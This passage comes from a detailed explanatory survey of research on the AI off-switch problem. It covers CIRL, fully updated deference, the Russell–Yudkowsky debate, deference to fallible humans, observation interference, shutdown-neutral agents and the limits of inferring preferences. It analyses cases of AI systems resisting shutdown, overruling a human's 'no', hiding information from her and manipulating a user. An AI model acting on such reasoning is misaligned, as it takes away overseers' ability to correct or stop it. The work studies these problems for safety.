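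He chose the 10 per cent error rate and the loss of 50 to make the example work, so they don't show how often real programmers would make such a mistake. But a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, and a theorem that assumes a correct model is least likely to apply in those cases.

### Specifying a prior instead of a reward

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued more generally that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions, and that the robot's performance will depend on the quality of the prior. Instead, they proposed training a model to predict a user's feedback on outcomes, and training an agent to maximise the model's predictions.

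Leike and colleagues also questioned CIRL's assumption that the human knows her reward function. If she could observe it, she could write it down for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, but people are not aware of all their preferences. They still credited CIRL with two insights that motivated their own work: that having an agent optimise a hidden reward function can help, and that much of the difficulty lies in communicating people's intentions efficiently.

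A prior is easier to get right than a reward function in one respect, because it only has to include the correct reward function. Suppose it gives that function a probability of one in a million. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each eliminate half of the remaining probability are enough to find it, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A very wide prior therefore slows learning, whereas Robbie's prior for paperclips makes it impossible. The robot also has to interpret the answers correctly, which no prior over reward functions can ensure.

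### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even to a robot that learns well. An AI that is uncertain about its true goal is supposed to let people shut it down because they know something about that goal that it does not. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the AI may do even better by first learning what they know, after which it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns later.

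Scott Alexander illustrated the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). A powerful AI thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips are probably wrong. It could guess between the other two or make half of each, but either way it expects only half of the possible value. If people left to themselves would do better than that by its standards, it should let them switch it off.

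At the start, all three theories are still open. If acting on the right theory is worth 1 and acting on a wrong one is worth 0, guessing is worth 1/3. Let c be how well the AI expects people to do, judged by its true goal, after they switch it off. If the AI can only guess or be switched off, it prefers being switched off whenever c is more than 1/3. With a million equally likely theories, c would only have to be more than one in a million, so enough uncertainty seems to make almost any AI defer.

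But the AI can also avoid the switch, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. If finding out reduces the payoff by k, this is worth 1 − k, so the AI will let people switch it off only if

c > max(1/3, 1 − k).

Suppose c is 0.6 and k is 0.05. The AI would rather let people switch it off than guess, but it would prefer to learn first, because 0.95 is more than 0.6. Adding more theories no longer makes much difference, because it lowers the value of guessing but affects the value of learning only by making the right theory harder to find.

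Arbital considers whether designers could prevent this by making the AI believe that it cannot learn its true goal. But the AI defers only if it expects people to act in ways that suit that goal. If they do, it can learn about the goal by watching them, and if they don't, it has no reason to defer. Uncertainty that it can never resolve does not affect its behaviour, because of the averaging argument. The AI also has a reason to stop people from changing the rule by which it learns, just as an AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop them from changing the goal.

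Milli and colleagues had already proved a similar result about their robot, which becomes less obedient as it learns and eventually follows only the orders it would have chosen itself. This is no problem if the robot has learned correctly. Harriet is better off when the robot ignores a mistaken order for tea, and people might likewise be better off if an AI that really knew what they wanted ignored a mistaken shutdown order.

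An AI that is willing to learn from people can still be dangerous if it has learned the wrong goal. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The humans tell it that, because it is unsure, it should let them switch it off. Instead it asks them for the colour, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The AI was willing to learn only about the colour, although people objected to the paperclips themselves.

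According to Arbital, people want an AI to treat an attempted shutdown as a sign that its reasoning about its goal will go wrong, even after it has taken the attempt into account. An ordinary decision-maker cannot think this way, because it updates on the evidence and then trusts the result. Arbital suggests that the Death in Damascus puzzle may be relevant. In the puzzle, Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that she will die in whichever of two cities she chooses. Like the AI, she has to choose while believing that her choice will be wrong, but Arbital does not claim to show how to design an AI that reasons this way.

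### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell said the argument rested on a misunderstanding of the proposal. The AI in the example is certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its designers gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours. He thought this merely repeated the familiar point that a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. An AI in a proper assistance game starts with a weak prior and gradually narrows it down. While it can still learn more, it acts cautiously and asks for permission.

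Russell also applied the off-switch game to an AI that plans to avoid shutdown so it can keep observing. Observing is itself an action, he argued, so if it might be harmful, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI should give people the chance to stop it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem.

Finally, he argued that a slightly wrong objective might not matter much. Suppose the prior excludes the true utility function U* but includes another, U′, and that an AI maximising U′ would give people at least 99.9 per cent of what they would get under U*. They would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

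Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop learning while it is still uncertain, either because it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty or because the evidence is not worth the trouble of collecting. It can predict that this will happen and will protect itself in the meantime. He expected that, for any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the average of the remaining objectives would by then be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but the AI would still not let anyone do so. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

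Yudkowsky is right about what happens once learning stops, and the off-switch game can show why. Suppose Robbie has learned all it can about Harriet and still thinks a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −6, for an average of 5.2. Suppose also that, as far as Robbie can tell, whether she approves the plan is unrelated to which value is correct. If she would reject it 40 per cent of the time, waiting for her decision is worth only 0.6 × 5.2 = 3.12, so Robbie should go ahead without asking, even though it is far from certain of the plan's value. Russell told Alexander that the AI will always offer people the choice unless it is already certain what they will decide. This is true when, as in the theorem, the human knows what the action is worth and the robot believes that she chooses rationally, but not in general.

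Russell is right that the paperclip example assumes its conclusion. The AI ends up with a terrible objective because Alexander gave it only terrible objectives to choose from, and Yudkowsky offers no proof that an AI with a much broader prior would end up somewhere similar. However, an AI whose prior includes the truth can still become confident of something false if its model of the human is wrong. Suppose Harriet prefers tea, but the app puts the coffee button under her thumb, and she presses it ten mornings in a row. A robot that starts with even odds, ignores the button's position and assumes that each order is 73 per cent reliable will reach odds of more than 20,000 to 1 in favour of coffee.

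Russell's 99.9 per cent refers to how well people do when the AI maximises the wrong function. This is a much stronger condition than the AI's function being nearly the same as the right one. Suppose an AI has learned to rate 999 of 1,000 plans correctly but gives the highest rating to the other one, which is disastrous. It will choose that plan even though it is right about 99.9 per cent of them. A more capable AI has more plans to choose from, so it has more chances to find one it has rated wrongly.

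The two also disagreed about how much progress the approach represents. Alexander had written that it only moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to get the rules for inferring preferences right the first time. Russell replied with the example of finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct, instead of asking someone to guess the answer, also moves the problem up a level, he said, so by Alexander's argument computer science has never made any progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that an AI that learns the wrong objective from such a rule will be no easier to stop than one given the wrong objective directly.

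Alexander had also reported MIRI's view that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game, because deep learning training has no obvious place for uncertainty about the objective. Russell replied that this applies only to systems based purely on deep learning. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use old-fashioned tree search, and future AI may combine learning with parts that people can program. Yudkowsky accepted that such programs appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments that their programmers fully understand. But he said nobody knows how to make one pursue actual paperclips rather than a webcam image that looks like paperclips.

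Alexander declined to say who was right. He thought the crux was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. He wrote that everything Russell says makes sense if this can't happen, and everything Yudkowsky says makes sense if it can. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky settled the question. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because every rule proposed so far had failed, but that does not prove that no rule can work. Russell could not show that any particular prior and model of human behaviour would lead an AI close enough to what people want.

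### Later contributions

The conditions that Milli and colleagues and Carey identified reappear in *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites both papers. It notes that deference weakens if the agent is overconfident about its objective or if people's interventions are not rational enough to be informative.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but adds a shutdown instruction to every action. The robot can block a shutdown or cause one. The model requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about what the robot otherwise does.

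*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The paper proposes a method that can modify any goal to meet four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button in 2015. An extension addresses the fifth requirement, which concerns new agents that the system builds and which utility indifference had failed to meet.

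## Deference under imperfect signals and weaker assumptions, 2017 to 2026

Carey's faulty robot and the robot that could not represent sore throats both ignored people because their models were wrong. A robot with a correct model may also have reasons not to defer. The human may make mistakes or observe less than the robot does, or the robot may weigh risks so that it prefers not to ask. Since 2017, researchers have worked out how much a robot would still defer in these cases, and some have designed agents that accept shutdown for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about what people want.

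### Which mistakes matter

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula for an error-prone human assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that the human's choices follow a particular curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, wanted a rule that needs neither assumption. They treat a human who errs as a rational player with a random goal, who maximises her true utility with some probability and otherwise minimises it. This works because she has only two options, so picking the worse one is the same as minimising her utility.

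The robot then needs five numbers:

- p, the probability that its plan is good for her
- G, the average benefit of a good plan
- B, the average harm of a bad plan
- g, the probability that she approves a good plan
- b, the probability that she rejects a bad plan

Waiting for her decision is worth

p × g × G − (1 − p) × (1 − b) × B,

and acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)B. The robot should therefore wait rather than act if

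(1 − p) × b × B > p × (1 − g) × G.

The left side is the harm she can be expected to stop, and the right side is the benefit she can be expected to block by mistake. In Russell's hotel example, p is 0.6, G is 30 and B is 20. If Harriet accepts 95 per cent of good hotels and rejects 80 per cent of bad ones, asking her is worth 17.1 − 1.6 = 15.5, compared with 10 for booking at once. (The printed theorem has b where it should have 1 − b, although the proof is right. A corollary has a similar slip, which would mean that the robot never prefers acting to waiting.)

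Wängberg and colleagues' proof multiplies averages together, which is valid only if Harriet is as likely to misjudge a very good hotel as a slightly good one, and likewise for bad hotels. They present the result as a complete answer for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, but a noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. For the noisily rational Harriet with β = 10, asking is worth about 16.5, but the five numbers give only 14.6, so a robot that used them would defer less often than it should.

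### How many mistakes end deference

Neth argues that even rare errors can be enough to stop a confident robot from deferring. In his version of the hotel example, where values range from −10 to 90, asking a Harriet who never errs is worth 40.5 and booking is worth 40. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

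This is more than 40 only if ε is below 0.5 / 41, or about 1.2 per cent. With Russell's original range of −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Harriet could be wrong up to 31 per cent of the time before Robbie stopped asking. With a range of −1 to 99, the limit would be about one error in 10,000. If Harriet ever makes errors, even rarely, a sufficiently confident robot will act without asking her.

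Robbie might mishear Harriet, or she might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or have a strategic reason to mislead the robot. Neth doubts that designing a robot to ignore these possibilities would work, because a robot that cannot imagine people misleading it would be bad at tasks that require an understanding of human psychology. One of his examples is Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals.

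Robbie still satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem, so it never expects to lose by hearing Harriet's answer. But the theorem assumes that Robbie can choose freely after hearing the answer, whereas deferring means not booking if she says no. If ε is 2 per cent, a no from Harriet is right about 84 per cent of the time. But booking a hotel she dislikes loses only 5 on average, while missing one she likes loses 45. Even after a no, booking is worth about 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 = 2.8, so Robbie would book whatever she said. Listening and then deciding is therefore worth 40, the same as booking at once, and deferring is worth slightly less.

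### Should the robot overrule her?

One reply is that Robbie is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, just as Milli and colleagues' robot was right to bring coffee when Harriet ordered tea by accident. Neth agrees that Robbie is behaving rationally and thinks the result is acceptable if Robbie's prior is reasonable. His objection is close to the one Leike and colleagues made to CIRL. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but if the robot defers only when its prior favours deferring, they have to get the prior right instead.

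Neth is most worried about permanent changes. Russell had imagined a robot whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange, and Neth points out that a confident robot might carry it out without asking. How much confidence this takes depends on how bad the robot thinks the side effect could be. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 99 per cent chance of being worth 50 and a 1 per cent chance of being a disaster worth −10,000, and people give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Acting is then worth −50.5 and asking 34.55, so the robot asks despite their errors. If it thinks people would only mildly dislike an orange sky, at −10, acting is worth 49.4 and asking 44.5, so it goes ahead. Fallible people can therefore still restrain a robot that takes the possible harm seriously, but may not if its prior puts that harm too low.

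### Agents that would rather not know

So far the robot has maximised expected utility, but many people give extra weight to bad outcomes and might want their machines to do the same. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability, so that a 90 per cent chance counts as 81 per cent.

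Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 20 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −10, and Harriet's answer is right 90 per cent of the time. To the cautious robot, acting at once is worth −10 + 0.81 × 30 = 14.3. If it asks and she says no, the two possibilities become equally likely. The plan is then worth −10 + 0.25 × 30 = −2.5, so the robot would drop it. If it asks and follows her answer, there is an 81 per cent chance of 20 and a 1 per cent chance of −10, and otherwise it gets 0. It values this at

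−10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.81² × 20 ≈ 12.9.

It therefore acts without asking. It would obey a no, and it avoids hearing one because the no might be wrong.

Agents that use ranges of probabilities can also avoid information. Suppose a robot believes a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, so it is worth 2 on average. The robot can ask Harriet about the plan, but it knows only that her answer has somewhere between a 20 and an 80 per cent chance of being right. After either answer, the chance that the plan is good could be as low as 27 per cent. A robot that judges by the worst case would abandon the plan whatever she said, so it prefers not to ask.

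A referee suggested to Neth that designers could avoid building such agents. He replied that this would be a significant loss, because people who dislike risk and ambiguity may want machines that share their attitude.

Neth sees a general dilemma for provably beneficial AI. Strong assumptions lead to interesting theorems but may not hold for real machines, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more machines. He allows that some assumptions in between may be "just right", but he thinks people know too little about future AI to be confident of finding them.

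### Robots that learn from a record of choices

The off-switch game leaves open where the robot's uncertainty comes from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), it comes from data. The human sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses this record to estimate her utility function. The robot may then keep the status quo, replace it with a new option, or let her decide. The human is boundedly rational, meaning that random noise affects her comparisons.

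Suppose the robot thinks the new option is better than the status quo by m on average, with a standard deviation of s, and let t be the standard deviation of her noise when she compares the two. With S = √(s² + t²), the paper's formula for the value of deferring, measured from the status quo, simplifies to

m × Φ(m / S) + (s² / S) × φ(m / S),

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. If m and s are both 1, acting at once is worth 1. Deferring is worth 1.02 if her noise is 0.75 and 0.90 if it is 1.5. If the robot has no uncertainty, s is 0 and the second term disappears, so, as in the original game, it gains nothing by deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

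Benavoli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to defer to a boundedly rational human, though it may not be sufficient. They advise against estimating her utility with a model that gives only a single best guess, as an ordinary neural network does. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a robot that used a single best guess never deferred. Robots that used three approximations of the full probability distribution did defer, and the differences between them were small. The simulations drew the human's utility from the same family of functions that the robots assumed, so they didn't test what happens when the robots' assumptions about her utility are wrong.

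*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the same authors, deals with people who cannot rank their options. Suppose one hotel is cheap but noisy, and another is quiet but expensive. Harriet cares about both price and quiet but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she has to choose, she may pick the cheap hotel on Monday and the quiet one on Tuesday. She has made no mistake, and she would always choose a hotel that was both cheaper and quieter. But a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her reversals as errors and may stop deferring to her.

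They solve this by letting her say that she cannot compare the two, and by having the robot learn a separate utility for each thing she cares about. If she is rational, deferring is then never "dominated", meaning no other action is better in the relevant comparison of utilities. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original game, because other actions may also be undominated, and the robot needs another rule to choose among them. They add that companies usually align language models by asking people to pick the better of two answers, without letting them say that neither is better.

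### When the robot sees more

People can also give unhelpful answers because they lack information that the robot has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues let the human and the robot each see things that the other cannot. They prove that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid shutdown.

For example, a robot might be about to update the software on Harriet's laptop. The update is worth 3 if it works. If it has a bug that deletes files, it is worth 1 if she has a backup and −5 if she doesn't. Only the robot knows whether there is a bug, only Harriet knows whether there is a backup, and neither can tell the other. There is a 50% chance of a bug and a 50% chance of a backup.

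Suppose the robot always asks. With a backup, the update is worth (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 on average, so she says yes. Without one, it is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so she says no. The overall average is 1. The pair can do better if the robot installs working updates without asking and consults her only about the others. When it asks, she can infer that there is a bug, and she approves only if she has a backup. The average rises to

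0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.75,

which is the most they could get even if they shared everything they knew. The robot bypasses her half the time, and both of them are better off. However, someone watching would find it hard to distinguish this robot from one that bypasses her for bad reasons.

If the robot could tell Harriet about the bug, it could ask every time and still get 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers the best average payoff. But they find cases where limited communication makes the robot defer less, because it lets the players coordinate on a better plan in which the robot sometimes acts without asking.

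An assistant may have a reason to hide information from the human. Emmons and colleagues studied this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). Suppose Harriet is choosing a hotel for tonight, and her assistant will book the next ten nights. She prefers either quiet hotels or central ones, and the assistant doesn't know which. A hotel of the kind she prefers is worth 2 more to her each night. Tonight she can choose between a quiet hotel and a central one. One of them, equally likely to be either, has much better reviews, which makes it worth 5 more to her. The later hotels all have similar reviews.

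If she sees the reviews and thinks only about tonight, she picks the better-reviewed hotel. Tonight is worth 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average, but the robot learns nothing about her taste and has to guess on the other nights, which are worth 10 in total. If the robot hides the reviews, she picks the kind of hotel she likes. Tonight is worth only 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, but the later nights are worth 20. The total rises from 16 to 24.5, so a robot that maximizes only her total payoff will hide the reviews.

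This incentive disappears if she can tell the robot which kind she prefers, which would bring the total to 26. It also disappears if she plays optimally, since she would then ignore the reviews herself to teach the robot her preference. Emmons and colleagues prove both points in general. They also show that an assistant must sometimes interfere even when the human plays optimally, because it can pass on its own information through what it lets her see. A noisily rational human can give the assistant another reason to interfere, since she may make better choices with less information.

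### Carey and Everitt's conditions

In these examples, the robot does what is good for the human without always leaving her in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define the two separately. In their model, the AI acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown, and the AI then decides whether to comply. They call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that is the better option given what the human has seen, whether or not she asks. They prove that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

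- The agent can tell from its observations exactly what the human values.
- The agent's own decision determines whether it shuts down.
- The human never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
- The agent knows everything the human has observed.

The laptop robot fails the fourth condition because it does not know about the backup. Surprisingly, the first condition leaves the agent with no uncertainty about the human's values, so it shuts down at the right times because it knows what she wants. Uncertainty does matter in another of their results, which shows that a shutdown-aligned agent will always obey the human's requests if it can never rule out that her request is right and a few other conditions hold.

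A shutdown-aligned agent is not necessarily obedient. Suppose a user is equally likely to value a conversation with a chatbot at 1 or at −1. One chatbot obeys her without manipulating her, which is worth 0.5 on average. Another manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It also stops at the right times, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she changes her mind and just wants it to do as she says, she gets −1, which is worse than having no conversation.

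Carey and Everitt therefore propose a stricter standard called shutdown instructability. The agent must obey every shutdown request, and it must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that she requests shutdown whenever it would be better. It must also be cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm on average. Without caution, the agent could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would never have reason to stop it. They prove that an agent that meets all three requirements leaves people no worse off on average than under a neutral baseline.

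An agent could meet the standard by maximising any reward subject to these three constraints. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what is good for the human, and a designer who could program that could give it to the agent as its objective. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human and penalising actions that are hard to reverse, but do not show that any of them would be good enough.

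### Designs that do not depend on uncertainty

Another way to make an agent accept shutdown is to change how it values being shut down. Soares and colleagues tried this with utility indifference, but their agent would build disobedient software for a gain of 0.01. Carey and Everitt analyse causal indifference, an improved version that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent scores each plan in two imagined worlds, one where the shutdown button is unpressed and one where it is pressed, with something outside the agent's control determining the button's state in both. It then adds the two scores. In the building-site example, obedient software scores 20 + 1 = 21, while disobedient software scores 20.01 − 1,000 = −979.99, so the agent builds the obedient software.

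An indifferent agent also gains nothing by influencing the button, since its objective counts both the world where the button is pressed and the world where it isn't, whatever the agent does. But it has no reason to keep people informed, so they may not know when to press the button. Carey and Everitt can guarantee good behaviour only by assuming that the agent leaves people vigilant.

Ranked utilities are another approach. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* begins with a robot that gets a bonus for complying with the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 1, the robot will ignore a shutdown instruction when doing so lets it complete 101 more tasks. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but the robot could no longer tell a good task from a bad one, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity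 plus 2. The solution is to score compliance and tasks separately. The robot compares its options on compliance first and uses the task score only to break ties.

The paper proves that this robot never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered or causes one she has not. But in the model, the robot receives her instruction before it acts, so the proof does not cover a robot that could talk her out of ordering a shutdown. Strict ranking also works badly when the top-ranked rule involves uncertain outcomes. A robot that ranked "do not kill" first might refuse to drive anywhere, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. The paper suggests that shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear, provided something else can take over safely, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

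Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five goals, ranked in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. Each goal has a weight large enough to outweigh everything below it. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game. For longer interactions, he bounds the probability of a violation, and the bound depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five goals and how well it plans. Strict deference can lead to a worse result, as in the laptop example, where a robot that always asks gets 1 instead of 1.75 unless it can also tell Harriet about the bug.

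### Having no preference about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to remove the agent's preference about shutdown. In Thorstad's restatement of the theorem that motivates this proposal, an agent that prefers staying on will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers being shut down will try to get it pressed. The same is true of the simplest design that Soares and colleagues considered.

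Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions. Its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and it doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it considers equally good. It plans by working backwards from its later choices, and whether it has tampered with the button doesn't matter to it in itself.

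His solution is an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It prefers collecting two coins in five steps to collecting one coin in five steps, but has no preference between either of these and any two-step future. This differs from indifference, because adding a coin to one of two futures would make an indifferent agent prefer that future, while this agent would still have no preference between futures of different lengths. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to stay on.

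Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement learning agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins, but reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. They measured "neutrality", which is highest when an agent chooses every possible length equally often, and "usefulness", the share of the available coins it collects for whatever length it chooses. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

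Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on the usefulness measure and still perform badly. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 100 coins in five. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always presses it and gets 100. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and her co-authors recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

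Thorstad doubts that this loss is necessary, because he thinks the theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also not be indifferent to defying them, which violates Thornley's last condition.

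Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they did not meet in training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If we swap a shutdown-favouring function's reward for being shut down with its reward for another state the agent can keep returning to, an agent that cares enough about the future will prefer to stay on. With nine such states, at most about one in ten of the reward functions would favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that real systems generalise from experience. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one.

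He finds some support in a follow-up to Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment. Researchers at DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply with the request, and all three stopped resisting. But his reply to Thornley relies on the agent caring about what people want and taking their request seriously as evidence. Neth's Robbie cares what Harriet wants but still books the hotel after she says no, because it thinks she has probably made an expensive mistake. An agent with no preference about how long it runs would not resist shutdown just because it thought the person asking was wrong.

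## Whether human behaviour reveals a single objective, 2018 to 2026

Robbie can overrule Harriet about the hotel only because its designers told it how often she makes mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that Robbie could not have learned this by watching her, however long it watched.

### One behaviour, many objectives

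Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns her wishes into actions, and includes her intelligence, habits and biases. R and p together produce her policy, π = p(R). The robot has to infer both p and R from π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows her entire policy, so it can already predict everything she will do.

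Suppose Harriet always takes tea when she could have coffee. At least three explanations fit:

- She is rational, and tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0.
- She is anti-rational, meaning that she always picks what she likes least, and tea is worth −1 and coffee 0.
- She takes tea whatever the rewards are, and both drinks are worth 0.

All three explanations predict that she will choose tea every time, so Bayes's rule never changes their relative probabilities. If the robot has to bring her a drink, it should bring tea under the first explanation, coffee under the second, and either under the third. A robot that starts by giving all three equal weight will value tea at (1 − 1 + 0) / 3 = 0, the same as coffee, and will still do so after watching her choose tea ten thousand times.

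Allowing for occasional mistakes doesn't help identify a person's objective. In the formula for a noisily rational person, reversing the signs of both the rewards and α, which measures her reliability, leaves every probability unchanged. If she picks tea 73 per cent of the time, she may prefer tea and usually choose what she wants, or prefer the alternative and usually fail to choose it.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour. The robot therefore risks large losses. If each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1, a robot that always brings tea might lose 2 points a cup. Tossing a coin to choose the drink reduces the worst case to an average loss of 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever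 the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in IRL, such as that zero reward fits any behaviour, but these are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which option is best. An observer who knows that a person is rational can learn more by watching her in new environments. But new environments don't help if the observer is unsure of her planner, because she could be anti-rational in all of them.

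### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Armstrong and Mindermann check whether preferring simpler explanations, as AIXI does, would solve the problem. They measure the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Turning a rational explanation into an anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. An explanation with no rewards is also about as simple as any other. A program that describes how Harriet thinks and what she wants can also work out what she will do. Adding a short instruction to predict that same behaviour whatever the rewards are turns the program into an explanation with no rewards. If the shortest realistic explanation of Harriet took 10,000 bits and the instruction took 50, the shortest explanation with no rewards would take at most 10,050.

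Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the no-reward account is much shorter than a realistic one, because a realistic account must include facts that behaviour doesn't determine. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account must specify how much of each price was due to bias. People from different cultures answer such questions differently, and the same person's answers change over time.

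This last argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses the realistic account in a single character. But an explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple, and that alone means a preference for simplicity can't settle which is right. A robot that thinks Harriet is equally likely to love or hate tea has no reason to bring it.

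### How much small mistakes matter

Designers usually avoid the problem by assuming that people are noisily rational, which excludes the anti-rational Harriet. Real people fit this description only roughly, so it matters how much error the assumption causes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, set out to characterise exactly which mistakes each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) works out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred rewards exceeds a given size. It concludes that very mild departures can lead to very large errors.

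An observer can also model a person's rationality correctly but be wrong about her situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard models are not robust to mistakes about the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

For example, Harriet walks to work across a field instead of taking the road, which is worth 0 to her. The field is muddy one day in ten, and she can't see it before she chooses. A dry crossing might be worth 1 to her and a muddy one −2, or they might be worth 0.8 and −0.2. Either way, crossing the field is worth 0.7 on average, so an observer can't tell from her choices which values are right as long as the chance of mud stays the same.

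Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the field is muddy half the time. The first pair of values would then average −0.5 and Harriet would take the road, so the robot rejects that pair. The second would average 0.3, so the robot accepts it. If the first pair is correct, the robot's mistake about the weather has led it to conclude that Harriet barely minds mud.

A mistake about her patience has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, she will turn down 8 points now for 10 points a step later, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A robot that assumes γ = 0.5 will infer that the later outcome is worth at least 16 points. If it can someday give her either that outcome or one worth 12 points, both without delay, it will wrongly choose the first.

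These results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does with real people. Some mistakes are harmless. For instance, a wrong belief about how often the human errs did not affect Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot. But the theorems undermine the hope that a roughly correct model of human behaviour will always lead to roughly correct rewards.

### What shared assumptions can do

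People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions could learn the rest from data.

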